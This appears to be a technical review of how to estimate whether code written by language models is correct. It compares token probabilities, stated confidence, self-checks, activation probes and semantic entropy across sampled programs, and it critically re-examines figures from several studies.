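A language model writes one token at a time and gives each a probability, given the prompt and the tokens so far. For a program of T tokens, the usual score is

average log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Raising e to the average log-probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks programs in the same order and is easier to read. Without the division by T, the number of tokens, the score is the log-probability of the whole text, which falls with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a program of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.82 and one of 100 tokens has 0.13, even though the probability per token is the same in both.

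Dividing by length removes this penalty, but it can hide a single doubtful choice. Suppose a program has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one token, a choice between < and <=, with a probability of 0.30. Its geometric mean is 0.978, so it ranks above a program in which every token has a probability of 0.97. In a program of ten tokens, the same doubtful choice would lower the mean to 0.88. Scoring a program by its least likely token avoids this problem, but a low probability may only mean that the model had several good variable names to choose from.

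The second score is the model's stated confidence: after writing the program, the model gets a new prompt that asks for a number between 0 and 1. The third also asks the model to check its work, but only for a "true" or "false" answer, and uses the probabilities behind that answer:

score = p("true") / (p("true") + p("false"))

If the model gives 0.54 to "true", 0.06 to "false" and the rest to other words, the score is 0.90.

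The fourth score is computed from the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on programs with known test results to predict from these numbers whether a program is right. A probe needs far more labelled examples than the other scores, and it also needs access to the network's internal layers.

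### What GPT-3.5 and Codex knew about their code

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of these scores and covers all of them except probes. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex, and the open model CodeGen2) wrote Python functions for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short problems. The models also filled in 1,988 missing lines in real Python projects and repaired one-line bugs.

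Raw scores can greatly overstate how likely code is to be correct. When GPT-3.5 completed a line with an average token probability above 0.9, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time. The score still helped to select better lines, because only a third of all the lines were correct.

Spiess and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. One is expected calibration error (ECE). The other starts from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. If a is the model's overall accuracy, then always stating a as the confidence gives a Brier score of a(1 − a). The skill score measures the improvement on that:

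skill = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a))

The confidence scores for the ten programs in the first section have a Brier score of 0.137. Giving every program a confidence of 0.7 would result in a Brier score of 0.21, so the skill score is 0.35. For comparison, the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

A low skill score can come from bad calibration or bad ranking. Platt scaling corrects most of the bad calibration, so the skill score after scaling mainly reflects ranking. The table gives both measures for GPT-3.5.

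| Score | ECE before rescaling: lines | HumanEval | MBPP | Skill after rescaling: lines | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Average token probability | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Stated confidence | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
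| Length of the code | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

On HumanEval, the total probability had by far the worst calibration but the most skill after rescaling. It is tiny for any long function, so its raw value is useless as a confidence score, but the way it ranks functions is informative. This ranking doesn't just reflect short functions being easier, since length alone had no skill. The average token probability (here an ordinary average, not a geometric mean) looked best calibrated on MBPP but had no skill there.

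The scores ranked differently for Codex. Its average token probability had a skill of 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.12 on MBPP, while its probability of "true" had almost none. On bug repair, no confidence score from either model had a skill above 0.05.

Skill scores aren't directly comparable with the AUROC figures from image research, but *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) reports both measures for individual lines of code. After rescaling, skill scores of 0.03, 0.13 and 0.22 corresponded to AUROCs of 0.61, 0.72 and 0.78. This suggests that the best score in the table is roughly equivalent to an AUROC a little above 0.7, and most of the others to well below that. ImageNet classifiers ranged from 0.77 to 0.88.

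In the study by Spiess and colleagues, rescaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but in many cases it did so by giving every program nearly the same confidence (bucket collapse). The rescaling also depended on the task. A fit on one set of short problems worked almost as well on the other set, but fitting the total probability on missing lines raised the ECE on whole functions from 0.08 to 0.54. The functions stayed in the same order, so this was purely a threshold failure.

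GPT-3.5 judged its completed lines better when the prompt included similar examples found by keyword search, with skill rising from 0 to 0.15. All three models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so we can learn little about current tools from the exact figures.

### A rescaling that cannot have changed the selection

In the short conference paper *When to Answer and When to Defer*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), who also studied code classifiers, tested a new form of Platt scaling on programs generated for MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The method gives wrong programs extra weight during fitting to penalize overconfident errors.

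| Method | DeepSeek-Coder-7B: ECE | Brier score | CodeLlama-7B: ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.223 | 0.273 | 0.108 | 0.220 |
| Platt scaling | 0.103 | 0.224 | 0.062 | 0.248 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.143 | 0.216 | 0.054 | 0.215 |
| Weighted Platt scaling | 0.072 | 0.162 | 0.045 | 0.172 |

Rathnasuriya and Yang also report over 70% accuracy at 80% coverage, and take this as a sign that calibrated abstention helps isolate reliable outputs. But the rescaling keeps the programs in the same order, so selecting the top 80% by raw score would have given the same programs and the same accuracy.

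The figure of 70% is also hard to interpret without the models' accuracy on all the problems, because it is compatible with anything from a perfect confidence score to a useless one. At 80% coverage, a score that ranked programs perfectly would raise an overall accuracy of 56% to 70%. If a model were already right 70% of the time, rejecting programs at random would give the same result.

On the data used for fitting, isotonic regression has the lowest Brier score that any order-preserving method can reach. It can lose that advantage on new data by overfitting, but weighted Platt scaling beat it by 0.04 to 0.05 on both models, a large margin for a method that only stretches the scores. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't explain the gap. The improvement in calibration may be real, but it needs a more detailed replication.

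### The least likely token in a code revision

When a model revises existing code, most of its output copies the input, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects ones that were never in doubt. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, therefore compared averages with the probability of the least likely token. They tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on three tasks: fixing 777 bugs, fixing 1,041 security flaws and carrying out 900 requests from code reviews.

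They measured ranking with Kendall's τ, which counts pairs in the right order minus pairs in the wrong order. When the outcome is only right or wrong and few scores tie, it converts to the more familiar measure:

AUROC = ½ + τ / (2√(2a(1 − a)))

where a is accuracy. The table converts the ranges across models, assuming an accuracy of one third in the first two rows and 60% in the last, which are typical values for these models.

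| Task and grading | Least likely token | Averages over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, same text as the real fix | 0.70–0.84 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Review requests, same text as the real revision | 0.69–0.86 | 0.74–0.87 |
| Security fixes, passes the security checker | 0.50–0.63 | 0.52–0.59 |

The probability of the least likely token ranked bug fixes better than the averages did, as Lin and colleagues expected, but it ranked review revisions worse. They suggest that a bug report from an automatic checker usually allows one fix, whereas a reviewer's comment leaves room for several. In that case, a low probability can mean that the model had several good alternatives.

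The scores in the first two rows are almost as good as those for image classification, but the grading probably raised them. A revision counted as right only if it matched the developer's text exactly, and token probabilities are predictions of text. On security fixes, where a checking tool accepted any text that removed the warning, the ranking was close to chance. When the researchers graded the same fixes by whether they brought the text closer to the real fix, the AUROC for the least likely token reached about 0.75 for the best model. So a good part of what token probabilities detect seems to be whether code is written in the expected way.

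On review requests, different scores again did better at ranking and at calibration. The averages ranked better, but after Platt scaling the least likely token had the lower calibration error, for example 0.21 against 0.31 for CodeLlama-70B. The averages for right and wrong revisions typically differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. Platt scaling needs a very steep curve to spread out such close scores, and the standard fitting procedure penalises steep curves.

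Lin and colleagues also criticize the averages because their rescaled values cover only a narrow range, so a developer can't set a threshold of, say, 0.8. This is a drawback if people want to read the score as a probability, but it matters less for abstention.

The researchers got their best calibration on review requests by sorting revisions into clusters and fitting a separate curve to each. This lowered the error for CodeLlama-70B from 0.21 to 0.10. Unlike a single curve, separate curves can change how revisions from different clusters rank against each other, so the method could also improve selection. However, the researchers report the settings that gave the best results, apparently on the test examples, so the gain is probably overstated.

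### Finding the wrong lines

A developer given a 60-line function with a confidence score of 0.6 still has to read all of it. Gros and Devanbu tried to score each line instead. They had GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, attempt 1,775 problems. When a program failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest change that made it pass. Gros and Devanbu counted a line as correct if this repair left it unchanged.

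Their probe compresses each token's activations to 32 numbers, takes the maximum of each number across the tokens in a line, and feeds the results to a logistic regression. GPT-4o's activations aren't public, so the probe used activations from a Qwen model as it processed GPT-4o's code. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong lines. The last two columns cover only RepoCod, a set of tasks from popular GitHub projects. The researchers trained the probes for those columns on the other problem sets.

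| Score | GPT-4o, all problems | Qwen, all problems | GPT-4o, RepoCod | Qwen, RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence for each line | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Probe, reader with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Probe, reader with 7 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Across all problems combined, token probabilities were the worst score by a wide margin, which is the clearest evidence here against the prediction from image research. The probes were the best and needed the least correction. Before any rescaling, their ECE for GPT-4o's lines was 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.26 for stated confidence.

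Most of what the probes detect must be visible in the code and the prompt. For Qwen's code, the larger reader is the same model that wrote it, so its probe could have picked up uncertainty the model had while writing. But the small reader's probe did almost as well, at 0.82 against 0.83, although the small reader could solve almost none of the problems itself.

The probes did much worse on kinds of problems missing from their training data. On RepoCod, the most realistic set, they were hardly better than the other scores in the table, and comparing several sampled programs worked better than any score in the table. On GPT-4o's HumanEval solutions, both probes fell to 0.55, while stated confidence reached 0.94.

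Part of this drop is unrelated to unfamiliar code. Wrong lines are much more common in RepoCod than in HumanEval, so when all the problems are pooled, a probe can score well just by detecting which set a line comes from. That doesn't help within a single set. Gros and Devanbu did not separate this effect from that of unfamiliar code.

According to Gros and Devanbu, two other studies from 2025 also used activations to predict whether code is correct. Bui and colleagues classified whole programs as right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues looked for risky lines using the activations at each line break.

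### Asking a model to check itself

The results so far suggest that self-checking works for some models and not for others. GPT-3.5's probability of "true" had some skill on short functions, and Codex's had almost none. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this more directly, but on multiple-choice questions rather than code. Five open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model then judged its own answers. The table compares the AUROC of the probability of "true" with that of the model's length-normalised likelihood for the same answers.

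| Model | Science: likelihood | Science: self-check | Misconceptions: likelihood | Misconceptions: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

With self-checking, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the science questions at a 10% error rate, compared with 1% of the questions when using the likelihood. But TinyLlama's AUROC on misconceptions was 0.36, which means that its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones, so abstaining on low scores would have raised its error rate. Changing the wording of the prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on misconceptions from 0.55 to 0.62.

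Phalod also tried the likelihood without dividing by length. This score needs no second prompt, and its AUROC for Qwen-7B on misconceptions was 0.74, higher than that of self-checking. The comparison isn't exact, because this score can also pick a different answer. Dividing by length is therefore not a safe default, which is consistent with GPT-3.5's results on HumanEval.

Self-checking sometimes improved the ranking of answers while making calibration worse, so a developer who wants to use it for abstention should test the ranking directly. The larger Qwen model was much better at self-checking than the smaller one, and current models may be better still because they are far more capable than either. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about as large as Qwen-7B, did not benefit, so size alone doesn't determine whether self-checking helps.

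### Confidence that code is secure

Code can pass every functional test and still be vulnerable to attack. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models to write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks. They counted a program as secure if it passed its functional tests and resisted a test attack. By this standard, 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, compared with 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Leading models of late 2026 are much better at coding than these three, so their rates are probably higher.

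The study measured calibration, but not whether correct programs scored higher than incorrect ones. Token probabilities were close to useless as estimates of the chance that a program was correct, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.80 for both models that provided them. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's programs scored above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted almost all of them. A much higher threshold might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

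Stated confidence was less extreme, with an ECE of roughly 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. Some of this overconfidence arises because the researchers asked how likely the code was to be secure assuming that it worked, but counted every program that didn't work as insecure. About 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked and 14% were counted as secure, so accurate answers to the question would have averaged 39%. The grading would still have made them look overconfident by 25 percentage points, about half the gap Siddiq and colleagues found.

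Their measure of misplaced trust is the share of all programs that were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8, which was 34% for GPT-4o-mini. In their discussion, they treat this as the error rate among confident programs, but that rate is higher. At most 14% of all programs can have been both confident and secure, so at least 71% of the confident programs (34 out of 48) were insecure.

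In a second test, the models had to fix known security flaws in real code repositories. Their calibration was much worse, with the ECE rising to about 0.7 for all three models. Much of the rise came from patches that didn't build, which again counted as insecure.

The most effective remedy was to run the functional tests first and discard the programs that failed, which were between 46% and 86% of the total. This lowered the ECE by 31% to 39%, partly because the grading then matched the question. Siddiq and colleagues also tried sending programs with low rescaled confidence back to the model for repair, but at most 2.4% of them became secure. For two of the models, the repair broke about 70% of the programs that had worked. A developer whose tool abstains over security therefore can't count on the same model to fix the code.

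## Sampling several programs and comparing what they do

A developer can estimate how likely a model is to write a program that behaves a certain way by having the model write the program several times and counting how often each behaviour occurs. If nine of ten programs behave alike, the model's probability of producing that behaviour is probably around 0.9, even if the programs' texts differ. This takes several times as much computation as writing the program once, but it doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities.

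### From samples to a score

The usual method has five steps:

1. Sample several programs for the same prompt, with enough randomness that they can differ. Most studies use 5 to 20.
2. Generate inputs, either by fuzzing or by asking a language model for some. Nobody needs to know the correct outputs.
3. Run every program on every input and record what happens, including crashes.
4. Put two programs in the same group if all of their outputs match.
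5. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

The simplest score is the share of programs in the largest group. Semantic entropy also reflects how the other programs are divided. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂, … of the programs, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose ten programs fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The largest share is 0.7, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when it is computed with natural logarithms. Ten programs that all behave differently have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The developer abstains if the entropy is above a threshold, and otherwise typically uses a program from the largest group.

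The largest share of sampled programs that behave alike estimates the probability of that behaviour, so it is a fairer test of the first prediction from image research than token probabilities are.

The method fails when the programs share a mistake. If all ten contain the same bug, they form one group with an entropy of 0, as ten correct programs would. Ren and colleagues found a case in HumanEval. The task asks for the even digits between two numbers, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B kept writing code that also returns larger even integers, such as 10 and 12. All 100 samples were wrong, but their entropy was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example in the prompt fits both readings, and finding even integers is probably a much more common exercise in the training data.

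### What disagreement proves

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output is right, at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a bound. They define incoherence as the chance that two sampled programs differ on a random input, and error as the chance that one sampled program gives a wrong output. Two programs can differ only if the first or the second is wrong, so

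incoherence ≤ P(first is wrong) + P(second is wrong) = 2 × error

If the programs differ in 30% of comparisons, the error must be at least 15%. But if they never differ (an incoherence of zero), the error can still be anything from 0% to 100%.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each task in MBPP and HumanEval, and ran them on 1,000 fuzzed inputs.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
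|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error, all tasks | 30% | 10.5% |
| Average error, tasks without disagreement | 19% | 5% |

Even when the programs never disagreed, an average of 19% of the outputs on MBPP were wrong. Some of these may have been marked wrong because of flaws in the benchmark, since Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference solutions incorrect.

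They also report that the method produces no false positives, but this applies to tasks, not individual programs. In the example with groups of 7, 2 and 1, the disagreement proves that at least three programs are wrong. The seven in the largest group may still be correct, and a developer who rejected every task with any disagreement would discard them. The size of the largest group is more useful for deciding whether to use one program than whether there is any disagreement.

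For GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, comparing ten revealed 72% and comparing fifty revealed 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the samples more varied, increased the share from 54% to 81%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 increased it only from 68% to 74%. The gains from more samples and higher temperatures are probably overstated, because both changes also add tasks on which the model errs only occasionally, and disagreement reveals those easily. A bug that all ten programs share is likely to be in most of the next forty too.

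### Comparing programs without running them

*Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes HonestCoder, a system that compares programs without running them. It samples 20 programs and compares each pair by their text, their syntax trees, how data flows between their variables, and their positions in a neural network's representation of code. The confidence is a weighted average of these similarities over all pairs. If it is below a threshold, the developer sees a refusal instead of a program.

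Li and colleagues report an AUROC 28% higher than the best earlier method's, on 2,265 Python and Java tasks and four small models. They count a task as passed if at least one of the 20 programs passes the task's tests, so the score mostly predicts whether the model can do the task at all. The score can also be wrong when programs look alike but behave differently.

Symbolic execution is a more rigorous alternative. It runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values, so a solver can search many inputs at once for one that makes two programs behave differently. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. They sampled five programs for each of 831 problems and treated two programs as equivalent if the tool found no difference within ten seconds.

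For GPT-3.5, the resulting uncertainty had a correlation of about −0.5 with the share of tests that the model's top answer passed, at every level of difficulty. This correlation should be negative, because high uncertainty should go with low correctness. The probability of the answer should have a strongly positive correlation with correctness, but the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.17. Grouping the programs with a neural network that judges whether one text implies another, the standard method for ordinary language, gave a correlation of −0.04 on easy problems.

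Their uncertainty score differs from semantic entropy because it adds −log p for each group without multiplying by p. In one of their examples, a single group has 99.95% of the probability and two others share the rest. Semantic entropy would be below 0.01, which means high confidence, but their formula gives 7.4. A group with very little probability can therefore make the model look very unsure, and the score depends heavily on the number of groups.

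Sharma and David also tested an abstention rule, counting an answer as correct if it passed at least 90% of its tests. The rule classified 81.2% of answers correctly and rejected a correct answer in 17.5% of cases. The remaining 1.3% must be wrong answers that it accepted. The paper gives this figure as 0.01%, but a single wrong answer among 831 would be 0.12%, so 0.01 is probably a fraction and means about 1%.

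Even 1.3% is lower than a developer should expect, because Sharma and David removed some of the wrong answers to balance the data. If half of the remaining answers were correct, the rule accepted 65% of the correct answers and 2.6% of the wrong ones, for a selective risk of 3.8%. If 80% of the model's answers are wrong in use, the same rule has a selective risk of 14%.

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to group programs on LiveCodeBench, and running the programs on test inputs worked best for all four models. Symbolic execution did much worse. It often timed out on complex programs and treated them as equivalent by default, and it explored impossible inputs, such as arrays of negative length.

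### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Wei and colleagues also ran the clearest comparison between entropy computed from token probabilities and entropy computed from behaviour. They sampled 12 programs per problem from each of seven models and grouped the programs by their outputs on inputs written by a language model. They then measured the correlation between entropy and the average share of hidden tests the 12 programs passed. For the last column, they drew six programs from the model and six from a partner model.

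| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Partner | Semantic entropy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | −0.09 | −0.74 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | −0.67 | GLM4-9B | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.27 | −0.69 | Qwen3-8B | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.11 | −0.67 | Qwen3-8B | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | −0.42 | −0.63 | gpt-oss-120B | −0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.20 | −0.60 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.71 |
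| gpt-oss-120B | −0.43 | −0.68 | gpt-oss-20B | −0.67 |

Token entropy was useful only for the two largest models, and for three others higher uncertainty went with slightly better programs. Semantic entropy correlated fairly strongly with program quality for every model. Wei and colleagues got almost the same results whether they weighted each program by its probability or just counted the programs. The method's value therefore comes from grouping programs by behaviour, and it works about as well with models whose probabilities are unavailable.

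The first prediction from image research is much more accurate when applied to what programs do. The estimated probability of a program's behaviour is a good guide to whether the program is correct, unlike the probability of its text, which is a poor one.

### Shared errors and mixing models

To see how often samples share a mistake, Wei and colleagues took six programs for each of LiveCodeBench's easy problems and kept the problems on which at least three were wrong. At most three programs could be right on these problems, so if five or six behaved the same way, they had to be wrong. Five or six programs behaved the same way on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and on 49% for Qwen3-8B.

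With three programs from each model, the share fell to 6%. Some of this drop is almost automatic, since a group of five must now include at least two programs from each model. But mixing helps for the same reason, because both models would have to make the same mistake.

Semantic entropy for a mixture splits into two parts:

entropy of the mixture = average entropy within each model + disagreement between the models

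The second part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the models' distributions over behaviours differ. Suppose six programs from one model all behave one way and six from another all behave a different way. Each model has an entropy of 0 and looks certain. The mixture has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, all of it from disagreement between the models. If both models split evenly between the same two behaviours, the mixture has the same entropy, but all of it comes from within the models. If all the programs behave the same way because they share a bug, both parts are zero, so the mixture's entropy doesn't reveal the bug either.

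The same split applies to deep ensembles of image classifiers, and it explains why sampling one model many times is not the same as using an ensemble. Repeated sampling is like drawing ten labels at random from a single network's softmax output, which only estimates probabilities the network has already computed. A second network adds information about what the first may have learned wrongly. Wei and colleagues mixed different models, some from different companies, whose mistakes should overlap less than those of networks that differ only in their starting weights.

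Mixing models can also lead a developer to reject a good program. If one model reliably solves a problem and the other reliably fails, the entropy is again 0.69.

The correlations in the table are weaker evidence for mixing than they first appear. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B improved the correlation from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone already had −0.74. The mixture of the two largest models did slightly worse than gpt-oss-120B alone. Mixing also changes the target, which becomes an average over both models' programs. The best case for mixing is gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which clearly beat either model alone.

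### Strict thresholds

A better test measures how many correct answers a developer can accept while letting through few wrong ones. Wei and colleagues picked a program from the largest group and measured the share of correct answers accepted when the threshold let through 5% or 10% of the wrong ones. The last two columns give the selective risk, calculated from the shares of correct answers that their accuracy figures imply (56%, 70% and 89% for the three models).

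| Model and partner | Correct accepted at 5% | Correct accepted at 10% | Selective risk at 5% | Selective risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 9.2% | 11.4% |
| with GLM4-9B | 72.5% | 78.8% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18.0% | 36.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| with Qwen3-8B | 48.9% | 77.4% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40.5% | 80.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 60.4% | 87.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

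Mixing models helped in every case, and most at the strict limit. This supports the prediction that ensembles help, at least on familiar kinds of problems.

For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B alone, the figure at 5% is almost exactly half the figure at 10%, as one would expect if many answers are tied at the lowest possible entropy. Dividing 12 programs into groups gives only 77 possible combinations of group sizes, and on many problems all 12 agree, so the entropy is 0. No threshold can accept only 5% of the wrong answers if about 10% or more of them have zero entropy. The evaluation software then interpolates linearly between accepting none of the tied answers and accepting all of them.

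A developer could reach that point only by discarding half of the tied answers at random, which halves the coverage but does not change the selective risk, as the table shows. The strictest rule available for these two models is to accept only unanimous answers, and for Qwen3-Coder-30B about one in ten of those is wrong. To reduce errors further, the developer needs another source of information, such as a second model or tests.

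Wei and colleagues built a system that uses both. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each write five programs and revise them using a problem's public tests. The system combines the share of programs that pass with the entropy of those programs. If the result is good enough, it returns a program from the largest group. Otherwise, it sends the problem to a larger model.

| Rule for accepting the small models' answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
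|---|---|---|
| Tests and entropy, lenient threshold | 81% | 18.2% |
| Tests and entropy, default threshold | 70% | 7.9% |
| Tests and entropy, strict threshold | 55% | 5.3% |
| Default, without Qwen3-8B | 77% | 13.0% |
| Entropy only | 74% | 25.6% |
| Public tests only | 65% | 31.6% |

Entropy alone did badly because sometimes only one or two programs pass the public tests, and a group that small agrees easily. With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the larger model, the whole system solved 86.1% of the problems. The strongest method using only the larger model solved 87.7% but took almost three times as much computation.

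### A study with much weaker results

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) appears to conflict with these findings. It reports that semantic entropy correlates with correctness on LiveCodeBench at only about −0.24 for three of four models and −0.28 for Claude Opus 4.5.

They argue that entropy ignores how much the groups differ. In two of their problems, ten programs split into groups of eight and two, so the entropy is 0.50 both times. In one problem, the groups differ on only 10% of the inputs, because the two programs in the smaller group crash on negative numbers, and the model's first program is correct. In the other, the groups differ on every input and both are wrong. He and colleagues therefore weight each group by its distance from the first program's group:

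uncertainty = Σ (share of programs in the group) × (share of inputs on which it differs from the first program)

This gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the first problem. In the second problem, the first program belongs to the smaller group, so the uncertainty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. (Comparisons that involve crashes can count for slightly less than a full difference.) Across the four models, the new score had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for semantic entropy.

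Most of that gap probably comes from how the programs were compared rather than from distance. Wei and colleagues ran the programs, whereas He and colleagues had a language model read them and judge which ones were equivalent. Methods that read code instead of running it had already done badly in other tests. When Wei and colleagues grouped programs with a network that judges textual implication, a threshold that accepted 5% of wrong answers accepted only about 5% of correct ones.

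An appendix to the study by He and colleagues supports this explanation. It reports a score labelled "SE" but doesn't define it. The score changes with the time limit for running programs, so it probably groups programs by how they behave when run. For GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC is 0.824 and its correlation is −0.54. The distance score's AUROC is 0.844, so measuring distance adds about 0.02, and running the programs accounts for the rest of the improvement.

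That still leaves a difference between −0.54 and the −0.60 to −0.74 that Wei and colleagues found. One likely reason is that He and colleagues tried to predict how many tests the first program passes, whereas Wei and colleagues predicted the average for all 12 programs. A single program's score is noisier, because that program may belong to a small group even when most of the others are correct. The models and test inputs also differed.

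Some other comparisons in the study by He and colleagues are hard to explain. One version of their score averages the distance over all pairs of programs. Apart from the treatment of crashes, this is exactly half of the incoherence that Valentin and colleagues defined, so the two should rank problems almost identically. But for GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC was 0.83 for the distance and 0.53 for incoherence. Most of this gap must come from the inputs or the implementation, not the idea behind the score. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are also nearly identical on four of the five scores, although one model solved 31% of the problems and the other 49%, so it's safer not to count them as two separate confirmations.

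He and colleagues also ran into the problem of ties. They chose thresholds meant to let through at most 5% of wrong answers, but on new problems these let through 6.4% on average. The two distance scores gave the same results to three decimal places. Both scores are zero exactly when all ten programs agree, so both thresholds probably accepted only the unanimous answers.

### A hundred samples per problem

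Code-MUE, by Ren and colleagues, also gives credit for partial agreement, but it considers all the programs together. It first fills a table W with the share of inputs on which each pair of programs behaves identically. It then divides the table by the number of programs N and computes its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N, which describe how the programs cluster:

uncertainty = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λ_N ln λ_N) / ln N

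If programs in different groups never agree on any input, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the programs, and the numerator is ordinary semantic entropy. Partial agreement between groups lowers the numerator. For groups of eight and two programs that agree on 90% of inputs, it falls from 0.50 to 0.14.

With 100 programs per problem, Ren and colleagues found correlations between entropy and correctness as strong as −0.99. They describe correctness as a yes-or-no outcome for one program, but such an outcome normally can't correlate more strongly than 0.87 with a graded score. They probably used the share of the 100 programs that passed. In that case, entropy and the pass rate come from the same programs, and if the wrong programs all behave differently from one another, entropy rises almost automatically as more programs fail. The result shows that shared bugs were rare enough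 to leave the correlation strong, but it is weaker evidence of whether a developer can trust a particular program.

For AUROC, they asked whether any of the 100 programs was correct, which is again a question about the task. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 and was mostly above 0.7. In a test of smaller samples, it fell from 0.78 with 100 programs to 0.77 with 25 and 0.64 with five. In the work by He and colleagues, AUROC fell less, from 0.84 with ten programs and ten inputs to 0.78 with three of each. The different targets may explain this, since a few samples are weak evidence of whether a model would succeed at least once in a hundred attempts.

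Sampling and comparing 100 programs took about 55 seconds per problem, nearly all of it spent writing the programs. Using five programs took about eight seconds, so 25 programs looks like a reasonable compromise for someone using Code-MUE.

High entropy can also be a false alarm. On another HumanEval problem, a model kept writing a correct but extremely slow program that timed out. Code-MUE never counts two timeouts as agreement, because the programs might have produced different outputs, so the entropy was very high. Abstaining may still be the right decision, since a program too slow to finish is of little use.

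### Easy and hard problems

He and colleagues also report AUROC within each difficulty level, so that telling easy problems from hard ones does not raise a score's AUROC. The table compares their distance score with semantic entropy as judged by a language model.

| Model and score | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, distance | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini, judged entropy | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
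| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, distance | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, distance | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, judged entropy | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

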